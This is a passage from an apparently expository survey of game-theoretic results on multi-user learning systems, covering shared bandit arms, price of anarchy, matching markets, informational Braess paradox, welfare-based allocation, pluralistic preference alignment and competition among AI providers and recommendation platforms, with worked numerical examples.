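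A planner could send one user to the second option, but that user would get 4 and could get 5 by ignoring the advice. A payment of at least 1 from the other user removes this incentive. A payment of 3 gives each user 7, which is also the Nash bargaining solution if each would otherwise get 5. Users who meet repeatedly could average 7 without payments by taking turns. To enforce this, they could threaten that both will choose the first option forever if either breaks the pattern. A user who cheats gains 1 now and loses 5 in the next round, so the threat works if users give each round at least a fifth of the weight of the one before.

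A lone user would get 10. Two users have only 14 to share, so no algorithm can give both of them 10, and the single-user guarantee fails. Each user can still get at least 5 by always taking the first option, because they will receive at least half of it.

Learning can even make both users worse off. Suppose both know that one option is worth 10 and the other 4, and a user who hasn't learned which is which picks at random. The table shows one user's expected reward.

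| | Other user doesn't know | Other user knows |
|---|---|---|
| This user doesn't know | 5.25 | 4.50 |
| This user knows | 7.50 | 5.00 |

Each user gains from finding out, whatever the other knows. But when both find out, each gets 5.00 instead of 5.25, because they no longer end up on different options by accident.

### The price of anarchy

The *price of anarchy* is the highest possible total reward divided by the total when everyone chooses selfishly. In the example it is 14/10, or 1.4. Researchers usually look for its largest value over a class of problems.

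Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Competing for Shareable Arms in Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits*, prove that when users know what the options are worth and share them equally, the ratio is at most (N + min{K, N} − 1)/N for N users and K options. This is 1.5 for two users and below 2 for any number. The ratio is highest when the second option is worth slightly too little to attract anyone. If it were worth 4.99 in the example, both users would still take the first, and the ratio would be almost 1.5. If it were worth more than 5, one user would choose it without being told to, and the total would be as high as possible.

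Xu and colleagues also give an algorithm for users who have to learn the options' values. Each user estimates the equilibrium from their own data and rotates through the places in it. With three users and options worth 1, 0.4 and 0.2, two users share the first option at any time while the third has the second. If everyone follows the algorithm, each user's regret grows only like log T over T rounds, and nobody can gain more than that by departing from it. But Xu and colleagues measure regret against the best reply to what the others are doing, so two users who get 5 each in the 10-and-4 example have no regret.

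The loss can be much larger when users have mistaken beliefs. Li and Duan (2025), in *Competitive Multi-armed Bandit Games for Resource Sharing*, study users who do not communicate, such as radio transmitters choosing channels. If several choose the same arm, one of them at random gets the reward, and the others get nothing and learn nothing. On average this amounts to an equal split. If the arms' average rewards are μ₁ > μ₂ > … and there are more arms than users, the price of anarchy is

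1 + (μ₂ + … + μ_N)/μ₁.

Li and Duan describe it as infinite, but it never exceeds N and grows without limit only as the number of users does. Users reach this bound if they hardly care about the future and start out believing that the best arm is more than N times as good as any other. They all crowd onto that arm and never discover that the others are nearly as good. Crowding alone reduces the joint outcome by less than a factor of 2, so any further loss comes from the failure to explore.

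In a simulation of this situation with ten users, the ratio was above 10, slightly more than the 9.7 that the formula gives for those rewards. In another simulation, where users cared about the future, the ratio was about 2. Most of the other arms were also much worse in the second simulation, so caring about the future explains only part of the difference.

### Recommendations and side payments

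Li and Duan prove that a planner cannot fix the worst case with information alone. This also holds in the 10-and-4 example, where both users already know everything and 5 is more than 4. The proof assumes that the planner's messages do not change what users believe about arms nobody has tried, which is reasonable if the planner has no data of its own.

Their remedy combines private recommendations with payments. In each round:

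1. Users report their estimates and the arms they intend to choose. The planner pools the estimates and works out which N arms to use.
2. If a user intends to choose an arm outside this set, the planner privately recommends a free arm in the set.
3. If n users intend to choose the same good arm, the one with the highest estimate of its value keeps it and pays (n − 1)/n of that estimate. The planner pays the others to move to free arms.
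4. Anyone who ignores a recommendation pays a large penalty.

In the 10-and-4 example, the user who keeps the first option pays 5, and the other receives 1 for moving. Each ends up with 5, and the planner keeps the remaining 4. The price of anarchy falls to 1, but only if the planner's income counts towards the total. The scheme guarantees users what they would have had under selfish choice, and here they get no more than that. To raise each user's reward to 7, the planner would have to return 2 to each of them.

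Li and Duan argue that the penalty also keeps users honest, but it applies only to users who don't choose the recommended option. Suppose one user estimates the first option's value at 10 and the other user estimates it at 8. The first user could report 9, still get the option, and pay 4.5 instead of 5 without risking the penalty.

### Rivals who want to be ahead

Rivalry can reduce exploration even when users take nothing from each other's rewards. Brânzei and Peres consider two players who each value their own total reward plus λ times the other's. The players are cooperating when λ = 1, neutral (caring only about their own rewards) when λ = 0, and competing when λ = −1. Competing players care only about the difference between their rewards, as two firms in a saturated market might. Both players get the full reward if they choose the same arm, so the scarce thing they compete for is the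 lead.

For example, suppose the risky arm either always succeeds or always fails, with equal probability, and the safe arm succeeds with a known probability p. The discount factor β is 0.9, and players see each other's choices but not each other's rewards.

| Players | Somebody explores if p is below |
|---|---|
| Competing | 0.66 |
| One player alone | 0.91 |
| Neutral | 0.91 |
| Cooperating | 0.95 |

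A lone player who finds that the risky arm works benefits from it forever, but a competing player leads for only one more round, because the rival sees them stay on the risky arm and copies them. Exploring is worthwhile for the competing player only if (0.5 − p) + 0.9 × 0.5 × (1 − p) is positive, so p must be below 0.66. Competing players still explore more than myopic players, who would explore only if p were below 0.5. Cooperating players explore the most because each also counts what the other gains from copying.

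Brânzei and Peres prove the same ordering in general. If the risky arm yields m on average and a lone player will explore it when the safe arm is worth up to g, competing players never explore it when the safe arm is worth more than (βm + g)/(1 + β). For very patient players, this limit is halfway between m and g.

Neutral players keep the single-user guarantee. The paper states that both players do strictly better than they would alone when p lies between the threshold for competing players and the threshold for a lone player. The example is an exception because one trial reveals everything, so the player who makes it has nothing left to learn from the other.

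Competing players lose the guarantee because they choose not to explore. If p is 0.8, a player who explored would average 0.86 per round, the same as a lone player, but a rival who waited and copied would get 0.88. So neither explores, and each gets 0.8. Each player can be sure only of not falling behind the other on average.

### When the scarce thing chooses

Freelancers can do only one job at a time and have their own preferences about whom to work for. *Competing Bandits in Matching Markets* (Liu, Mania and Jordan, 2019) models this by giving each arm a ranking of the users. If several users choose the same arm, the one it ranks highest gets the whole reward and the others get nothing. Users do not know at first how much each arm is worth to them.

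The benchmark is a *stable matching*, in which no user and option would both prefer each other to their current partners. If both options in the 10-and-4 example prefer the first user, the only stable matching gives that user 10 and the other 4. The total is 14 without any payments, but the second user does worse than under equal sharing. An algorithm that gives the second user 4 in every round has no regret against this benchmark.

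A stable matching does not always give the highest total value. Suppose the first user values two options at 10 and 9, the second values them at 10 and 1, and both options prefer the first user. In the stable matching, the first user gets the first option and the second user gets the other, for a total of 11. Swapping would raise the total to 19. If users can pay each other, the second can pay the first between 1 and 9 to swap, which leaves both better off. *Learning Equilibria in Matching Markets from Bandit Feedback* (2021) studies how to learn both the matching and the payments from observed rewards.

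Liu and colleagues first analyse a platform that gives every user a fixed number of trials of each arm, then collects their rankings and computes the stable matching that is best for users. Each user's regret against their best stable match grows logarithmically with the number of rounds if the platform sets the right number of trials. Choosing that number requires knowing how close in value the arms are.

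It must also allow for the user who finds the choice hardest, because that user's uncertainty can harm someone else far more than it harms them. Suppose the first user values the two options at 10 and 9.9, the second values them at 4 and 10, and both options prefer the first user. If the first user picks the second option by mistake, they lose only 0.1 per round, but the second user is left with the first option and loses 6.

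In the paper's other method, users rank the arms by their upper confidence bounds and the platform computes a new stable matching in every round, so no fixed testing period is needed. This method guarantees low regret only against a user's *worst* stable match. An example with three users and arms A, B and C shows this limit. User 1 likes A best and B second, user 2 likes B best and A second, and user 3 likes C best. Arm A ranks the users 2, 3, 1, arm B ranks them 1, 2, 3, and arm C ranks user 3 first.

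If early bad luck makes user 3 rank A above C, then in the platform's calculation user 3 asks for A and displaces user 1. User 1 then asks for B and displaces user 2, who asks for A and displaces user 3. User 3 ends up with C, which is their best arm, and never finds out that A is worse. Users 1 and 2 permanently get their second choices. The result is stable, but users 1 and 2 would both prefer the other stable matching, in which everyone has their favourite.

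Zhang, Wang and Fang (2022) and Kong and Li (2023) later proved guarantees measured against the best stable match for markets without a central platform, according to *Improved Bandits in Many-to-one Matching Markets with Incentive Compatibility* (2024).

Liu and colleagues also examine whether a user could gain by submitting false rankings. If everyone else ranks by upper confidence bounds and there is only one stable matching, the most a user can gain grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds. They leave open whether users can gain more when there are several stable matchings. Low-ranked users can also benefit from other users' exploration. In a simulation with 20 users whom every arm ranked in the same order, the lowest-ranked user did better than they would have with their stable match, probably because higher-ranked users sometimes left better arms free while trying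 others.

### When drivers learn about another road

On a congested road, each extra driver slows the others. *Informational Braess' Paradox* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2016) shows that telling some drivers about a road they did not know can make their own journeys longer. The title refers to an older result by Dietrich Braess, in which adding a road slows everybody down.

In one of their examples, restated here in minutes, drivers can take a bypass or go through the town. Drivers who go through the town take road 1 or road 2, then road 3 or road 4.

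| Road | Minutes when x thousand drivers use it |
|---|---|
| Road 1 | 5x |
| Road 2 | 7.5 + 10x |
| Road 3 | 13.3x |
| Road 4 | 20 |
| Bypass | 10x |

A group of 3,250 drivers knows roads 2 and 3 and the bypass. Another 1,000 drivers know roads 1 and 4 and the bypass. In equilibrium, 750 of the first group drive through the town and 2,500 take the bypass, while the second group all use roads 1 and 4. Every journey takes 25 minutes.

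Now a navigation app tells the first group about road 1. If only one driver learned of it, that driver could combine roads 1 and 3 and arrive in 15 minutes. But when the whole group knows, 1,500 of them take that route and slow down road 1, so the second group switches to the bypass. In the new equilibrium, every journey takes 27.5 minutes.

The earlier argument, that extra data cannot hurt a user who follows the best policy, fails here because other drivers switch routes in response and so change which roads are crowded. At equilibrium, the only remaining guarantee is that no driver can save time by switching to another route they know.

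Acemoglu and colleagues identify the networks in which extra information can never hurt the drivers who receive it, whatever the delays on each road. These networks consist of one or more sections in a row, and within each section every route has a road that no other route uses. Few real networks are like this, and they conclude that route guidance may make traffic worse. However, for other networks they prove only that some pattern of delays would make extra information hurt the drivers who receive it, not that the actual delays do. Also, if the second group had known every road from the start, giving the first group full information could not have lengthened its journeys in this network.

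### Allocating by welfare instead of accuracy

In *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) argue that learning systems used on people always allocate something scarce, and that designers should therefore aim for social welfare and not just accuracy. They measure welfare as the average of w(x) × u(x, y; π), where u is the benefit person x with outcome y gets from allocation policy π, and w(x) is the weight the planner gives that person. Maximising accuracy is the special case in which everybody has the same weight and the only benefit is a correct prediction.

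One of their examples is a school that uses a model to decide which students get extra help with a final exam. Suppose one place is left. With help, Anna would pass with probability 0.9 and Ben with probability 0.6, but passing is worth 2 to Anna and 5 to Ben. A school that wants as many passes as possible chooses Anna, while one that maximises expected benefit chooses Ben, since 0.6 × 5 = 3 is more than 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

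Even with better predictions of who will pass, the school has to find out what passing is worth to each student, and students who want the place have a reason to exaggerate. If Anna claimed a value of 4, her apparent benefit would rise to 3.6 and she would get the place. Charging for places would discourage exaggeration but would favour students with more money. When places are limited, applicants also have to outdo each other instead of meeting a fixed standard. They could all spend a month on coaching without changing who is admitted.

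Rosenfeld and Xu treat even accuracy as a scarce resource, because a model that is right about some people will be wrong about others. The comparison with school places is imperfect, because a better model can make correct predictions for more people without taking any away from others. Rosenfeld and Xu acknowledge this when they say that the supply of accuracy depends on the class of models. They also acknowledge standard objections to welfare economics, including the difficulty of comparing benefits between people and the need for a central planner.

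Maximising average welfare guarantees nothing to any particular user. In the 10-and-4 example with equal weights, every division of the 14 is equally good, including one that gives a single user everything. Rosenfeld and Xu note that a planner can also require a minimum benefit for everyone. That minimum would replace the single-user guarantee, but the planner has to choose a level that the available resources can support, which in the example is at most 7.

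## Users who want different things, and AI providers with aims of their own

The global optimum is a single target only because every user gets the same expected reward from the same algorithm. When preferences differ, the same algorithm can give users different expected rewards, and the best algorithm for one user may be poor for another. If all users must share one policy, the provider needs a *welfare function*, a rule that combines an algorithm's rewards for all users into a single score.

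### Three rules that choose differently

Suppose three programmers share a coding assistant, and the provider can release only one of three versions. The table shows how many minutes a day each version saves each programmer, compared with having no assistant.

| Version | Dana | Emil | Farah | Total | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 12 | 6 | 1 | 19 | 72 | 1 |
| Balanced | 6 | 7 | 3 | 16 | 126 | 3 |
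| Quiet | 4 | 4 | 5 | 13 | 80 | 4 |

The utilitarian rule picks the eager version, which has the highest total saving. The Nash rule, which Baek and Farias use to divide the burden of exploration, picks the balanced version because it has the highest product of gains. A worst-off-first rule picks the quiet version, because its lowest individual saving is the highest of the three. Each programmer also has a different favourite. If the provider could give each of them their favourite, they would save 24 minutes in total, five more than with the best shared version.

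The utilitarian and worst-off-first rules require the provider to compare benefits between people. If a minute is worth three times as much to Farah as to the others, the utilitarian rule switches to the quiet version and the worst-off-first rule switches to the balanced one. The Nash rule doesn't depend on units, so it still picks the balanced version.

The Nash rule depends instead on what each person could get without an agreement. Suppose Farah could save two minutes with an assistant that learned from her alone. The eager version would leave her worse off than that assistant would. The Nash rule would count only her gain above two minutes and choose the quiet version. The utilitarian rule would still choose the eager version, and Farah would lose the single-user guarantee.

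### Training one model on several people's preferences

Developers usually train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, and pool the choices of everyone they ask. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, cite research showing that this method can give minority groups too little weight. They propose to estimate each person's preferences separately and then choose explicitly how to combine them.

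The paper assumes a person's utility from an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features, with weights θₙ for person n. It summarises a model by its *impact* ψ, which measures how much of each feature the model's choices deliver on average, compared with choosing at random between the two options. Person n's welfare is θₙ · ψ. The main theorem shows that the achievable impacts form a convex set, so finding the model with the highest total welfare becomes a standard linear optimisation problem.

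Setting a minimum for one person's welfare removes part of this set, and what remains is still convex. Wojtowicz and colleagues can therefore maximise total welfare subject to limits on the harm to an individual or a group. In the programmers' example, a minimum saving of three minutes would rule out the eager version, a minimum of four would leave only the quiet one, and no version could meet a minimum of five.

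In the linear model, a provider can always guarantee that nobody does worse than under random choices, which give everyone a welfare of zero. That is a low standard, but sometimes no higher one is possible for everyone. If two people have exactly opposite preferences, one loses whatever the other gains above zero. The guarantees apply to expected welfare and assume that the provider knows what people want.

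Under the utilitarian rule, Farah could also get the quiet version by tripling her claimed savings. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that nobody gains by lying if the provider follows the preferences of one randomly chosen person. In the example, this rule would save on average 7.3 minutes for Dana, 5.7 for Emil and 3.0 for Farah, a total of 16. Voting separately on each choice the model will face also removes the incentive to lie, because a vote records which option a person prefers but not how strongly.

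### More models can mean less choice

Competing platforms could avoid the compromise by serving different groups, but they may all choose the same model. In *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026), platforms choose models from a shared pool, and each user goes to the platform whose model suits them best. In one example, two platforms serve two equally large groups of users. Model 1 scores 0.90 with the first group and 0.35 with the second, while model 2 scores 0.85 and 0.80. Each platform adopts a different model, and users get an average score of 0.85.

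When a third model becomes available, both platforms adopt it and the average falls to 0.84. This would happen if the new model scored 0.95 for the first group and 0.73 for the second. A platform that kept model 2 would serve only the second group and earn a payoff of 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40. If it adopted the new model, it would share both groups with its rival and earn 0.42. The second group then loses the model that served it best.

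### Providers that want to influence users

The platforms in these models only want to attract and keep users. Other providers care about what users do. A drug company that sponsors a medical assistant may want doctors to prescribe its drugs, including doctors who use a rival's assistant. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask when competition among such providers serves a user almost as well as a provider that shares the user's aims.

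Let u(a, y) be the user's utility from action a when the state of the world is y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be provider i's. The providers satisfy *approximate market alignment* if there are weights wᵢ ≥ 0 that sum to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and state

|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε.

In words, some weighted average of the providers' aims matches the user's aim to within ε. No single provider needs to be close.

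Suppose two companies each make one drug, and a doctor must prescribe one of the two. Each company values the patient's health, plus a bonus of 0.2 if the doctor prescribes its own drug. The average of their aims is health plus 0.1, whichever drug the doctor chooses. The constant doesn't affect the choice, so the condition holds with ε = 0.

In the version with the strongest guarantee, each provider commits to a policy for answering questions, and the user then picks the one provider whose policy serves them best. Collina and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium the user gets at least U* − 2ε, where U* is what a perfectly aligned provider would give them.

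Suppose the user's utility is more than 2ε below U*. Any provider could then win the user by adopting the policy of a perfectly aligned provider. In equilibrium, no provider gains by doing so, so each likes the current outcome at least as much as the one that is best for the user. The weighted average of the providers' utilities is therefore at least as high under the current outcome. But that average tracks the user's utility to within ε, so the user can be at most 2ε below U*, a contradiction. In the example, if the doctor always prescribed company 1's drug even though company 2's was better for half the patients, company 2 would gain by offering honest advice.

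Competition does not remove a bias that the providers share. When the doctor can also prescribe nothing, both companies are biased toward a sale. The average of their aims then adds 0.1 to the value of either drug and nothing to the value of not prescribing. The smallest possible ε is 0.05, so the theorem guarantees only that the doctor loses no more than 0.1.

The user must also be able to work out how good each provider's advice is. Collina and colleagues suggest that users could do this during an evaluation period before signing a contract, but they acknowledge that their model requires a lot of both users and providers. If the user consults every provider instead of choosing one, the simplest version of the theorem also requires that an aligned provider be able to tell the user enough to identify the best action.

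### Testing whether biases cancel out

To test the condition, Collina and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini score 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. They used its scores under an "everyday person" prompt as the user's preferences, and its scores under 100 rewordings of that prompt as the providers' aims. In a second test, on the film-rating dataset MovieLens, they used people's average rating of each film as the user's preferences.

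With all 100 variants, the best weighted combination had a mean squared error 52% lower than that of the best single variant on ETHICS, and 75% lower on MovieLens. When the weights had to sum to 1, the reduction on MovieLens was 71%. A simple average did worse than the best single variant on MovieLens, so the weights matter. The theorem requires only that suitable weights exist, and neither the user nor the providers need to know them.

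These tests make the condition easier to satisfy. Rewordings of one prompt differ partly at random, and random differences cancel out more easily than commercial interests do. Collina and colleagues got similar results with six more distinct personas, such as a utilitarian and a legal analyst, but one model still played all of them. The user in the ETHICS test was also a language model. The tests also used mean squared error, which averages over many cases, whereas ε is the largest error in any case.

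A separate set of simulations tested the competition itself, with up to six providers and nine actions. The user's utility never fell below the theoretical lower limit and usually exceeded it, sometimes by a large margin. Going from one provider to two brought a large improvement in most cases.

### Many users with different aims

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to N users who want different things. Each provider j now has a utility uⱼ that depends on what all the users do. The paper uses two conditions.

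*Weak market alignment* requires non-negative weights λⱼᵢ and wⱼᵢ, constants cⱼ and cᵢ, and functions Fⱼᵢ, such that

- for each provider j, |uⱼ(a₁, …, a_N, y) − Σᵢ λⱼᵢFⱼᵢ(aᵢ, y) − cⱼ| ≤ ε_P, and
- for each user i, |uᵢ(aᵢ, y) − Σⱼ wⱼᵢFⱼᵢ(aᵢ, y) − cᵢ| ≤ ε_U.

Each provider's aim splits into a separate aim for each user. For every user, some weighted combination of the providers' aims matches what that user wants. A provider whose aim is part of a user's combination must also give that user some weight in its own utility.

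*Strong market alignment* requires that for each provider j

|uⱼ(a₁, …, a_N, y) − Σᵢ λⱼᵢuᵢ(aᵢ, y) − cⱼ| ≤ ε,

and that every user has a positive weight with at least one provider. Each provider then wants, to within ε, a weighted sum of what the users themselves want. It may neglect some users, but it has almost no reason to want any of them to choose badly. Both conditions need to hold only for some group of providers in the market.

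If providers can offer each user a different policy, weak alignment is enough. In every equilibrium, each user i gets at least

Uᵢ* − 2ε_U − 2ε_P × Σⱼ wⱼᵢ/λⱼᵢ,

where Uᵢ* is what user i would get from a perfectly aligned provider that used only the information common to the whole group. The single-user proof applies to each user in turn, because a provider can change its policy for one user without affecting the rest. This is a guarantee for every user and not only for the average. The providers in this model already have their information, however, so it concerns whether they pass that information on, and users gain nothing from one another's data.

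With one policy for everybody, weak alignment no longer guarantees anything useful. This example uses the paper's construction with specific numbers. Two users must each find the right option out of 20. A user gets 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.1 for not answering, so a user without information doesn't answer. Two providers know which option is right. Provider 1 gets 1/3 if user 1 answers correctly and 2/3 if user 2 doesn't answer. Provider 2 has the same payoffs with the users swapped.

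Weak alignment holds exactly, yet revealing nothing is an equilibrium for the two providers. Each provider then gets 2/3, and would get only 1/3 if it told both users the answer. Each user gets 0.1 in this equilibrium instead of 1. Both providers revealing the answer is also an equilibrium, because neither can change the outcome by withholding it alone.

With personal policies, mutual silence is unstable because each provider gains by breaking it alone. Provider 1 can raise its payoff from 2/3 to 1 by telling only user 1, and provider 2 can do the same with user 2. If both do so, each user gets 1, but each provider gets 1/3, less than if both had stayed silent.

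Strong alignment restores the guarantee for a shared policy if some policy, such as revealing everything the provider knows, is best for all users at once. Each user then gets at least Uᵢ* − 2ε/λᵢ*, where λᵢ* is the largest weight that any provider in the group gives that user. If no such policy exists, a provider can use the first message to ask users who they are and treat each accordingly. A similar guarantee holds if having one fewer message reduces users' utility only slightly. Collina and colleagues prove that strong alignment is sufficient in these cases, but not that it is necessary.

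New users can also harm existing ones when everyone shares a policy. In the paper's example, a single provider tells its only user the truth, giving that user a utility of 1. Then a second user arrives, whom the provider would rather keep inactive. The provider now gives neither user any information, and the first user's utility falls to 2/3. With personal policies and competing providers, new users don't weaken existing users' guarantees.

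Collina and colleagues tested how demanding the conditions are by comparing language models' answers to American opinion surveys with those of demographic groups, treating the groups as users and the models as providers. Combinations of models matched each group better as the number of models grew, though some groups remained harder to match. The "very conservative" were consistently the hardest political group to match.

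Strong alignment was harder to satisfy, with an average error 30–40% larger. The guarantee multiplies this error by 2/λᵢ*. For the worst-served group, 1/λᵢ* was about 7 with the best single model and over 10,000 with the worst. Even with the best model, an error of 0.01 would allow a loss of 0.14. Adding one or two models lowered the typical factor by orders of magnitude. The models were not competing for these groups, so the test covers only the conditions, not the results of competition.

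### Steering a system that others also use

Users can try to influence a system by ignoring what they don't want more of. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, shows that their success depends on what other users do. In the paper's model, a user decides deliberately whether to accept a recommendation, but impulse determines how long they stay with it. The provider maximises the time users spend.

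Suppose some users of a music app want calm music while they work. They value each recommendation of calm music at 10 and each recommendation of a popular singer at 8, but they would listen to the singer for 20 minutes and to calm music for 10. If all users were like this, they could refuse the singer, and the app would play calm music from the start.

Suppose these users make up 80% of the audience and the other 20% are fans who prefer the singer. The app gives each recommendation 0.9 times the weight of the one before. The table shows the expected listening time per user, calculated from Shirali's equations, when the calm listeners refuse the singer.

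| When the app offers fans calm music, they | App plays calm music first | App plays the singer first |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse it | 116 minutes | 112 minutes |
| Accept it | 111 minutes at most | 112 minutes |

If the fans refuse calm music, the app can start with it and identify the fans by their refusals. If they accept everything, the app can identify them only by playing the singer, so it does that first for everyone. The calm listeners, who are four-fifths of the audience, then have to refuse the first recommendation and get nothing from it.

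Refusing is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead. They give up a reward of 8 now to get 10 instead of 8 from every later recommendation. If r_b is the reward from the content they want and r_a the reward from the tempting alternative, they refuse only if their effective horizon is longer than

r_b/(r_b − r_a) = 10/(10 − 8) = 5 recommendations.

Less patient users accept the singer and keep getting the singer. They receive 8 per recommendation, but could have had 10 if everyone had shared their taste. Having more users on the app therefore makes them worse off, even though nothing is scarce and the app has more information.

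A "not interested" button can help even if pressing it lowers the user's utility. If it lowers utility by 1, the required horizon falls from 5 recommendations to 3.5. Pressing the button signals what the user wants, so the user no longer has to refuse the singer every time. These results are purely theoretical and assume that the app starts with an accurate model of how each kind of user behaves.

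### Agents that compare platforms

A software agent could instead compare several platforms' recommendations for its user. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies when this is better than staying with one platform. Each of n platforms offers an item with a true value r between 0 and 1 and may exaggerate that value by reporting r + λ(1 − r). With λ = 0.5, an item worth 0.4 is reported as worth 0.7. The agent learns the true value only of the item its user consumes.

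If the agent takes reports at face value, there is an equilibrium in which every platform claims a value of 1 and the agent in effect picks at random. The proposed remedy is for the agent to keep a record of how much each platform has exaggerated to its user and subtract this from the platform's next report. The parameter η sets how strongly the latest experience changes the record, and ν sets how much random noise affects the agent's choice.

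Let *Gain* be the average amount that users would gain over their original platforms if agents saw true values but chose with the same noise. After T interactions per user, Zheng and colleagues prove that

average gain over the original platform ≥ Gain − nΨ/T − δ/(2ν),

where Ψ = Σ [1 − exp(−(1 − η)ᵏ/ν)], summed over k = 0, 1, 2, and so on.

The term nΨ/T is the loss while agents learn which platforms exaggerate. It grows with the number of platforms because each interaction checks only one of them. Adding users does not reduce it because each agent relies on its own user's experience. The last term accounts for platforms that change how much they exaggerate. In it, δ is the most that the difference between reported and true value can vary for any user and platform. Constant exaggeration does no lasting harm because the agent learns to subtract it.

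For example, with 20 platforms, a Gain of 0.2, δ = 0.02, ν = 0.1 and η = 1, the last term is 0.02/0.2 = 0.1, which leaves a margin of 0.1. Ψ is almost exactly 1, so the learning loss is 20/T, and the bound guarantees that users do at least as well on average as with their original platforms after about 200 interactions each. With η = 0.2, Ψ is 13.4 and the number of interactions rises to about 2,700. If δ were 0.04, the last term would equal the Gain, and the bound could not guarantee this result after any number of interactions.

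The bound can be very cautious. In a simulated market with 16 platforms, it required 1,465 interactions, but average utility already exceeded that of the original platforms at 128. Users can still lose utility early on. Suppose a user's original platform offers items worth 0.5, one of 19 new platforms offers items worth 1, the other 18 offer worthless items, and all claim a value of 1. With η = 1, the user's average utility over the first ten interactions is at most 0.15.

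This guarantee covers only the average across users, unlike the one for personal policies. The proof treats each user's records separately, so the same bound holds for an individual if their own gain replaces the average. But a user whose original platform already suits them best may have no gain for the bound to guarantee. In simulations with 16 artificial platforms that learned how much to exaggerate, users gained 0.048 on average after 4,096 interactions, but about a third were worse off than with their original platform.

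A test with Amazon data was less favourable. Zheng and colleagues divided 2,048 musical products into 32 virtual platforms and measured an item's value by how closely its description matched the user's query. With 16 of the platforms, keeping records raised average utility, but the average was still about 0.008 below that of the original platforms (95% interval −0.016 to 0.0004). About two-thirds of users did worse than if they had stayed.

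Even agents that saw true values would have lost 0.007 on average, because the platforms differed too little for such noisy choices to find the better item reliably, so exaggeration was not the main cause of the loss. With less noise (ν = 0.03), the average was slightly positive, but the interval still included zero. The average was clearly positive, at about 0.009, when the team measured value by predicted star ratings instead. Those predictions were no more accurate than ones that ignored the match between user and product, so this result does not show whether real shoppers would benefit.
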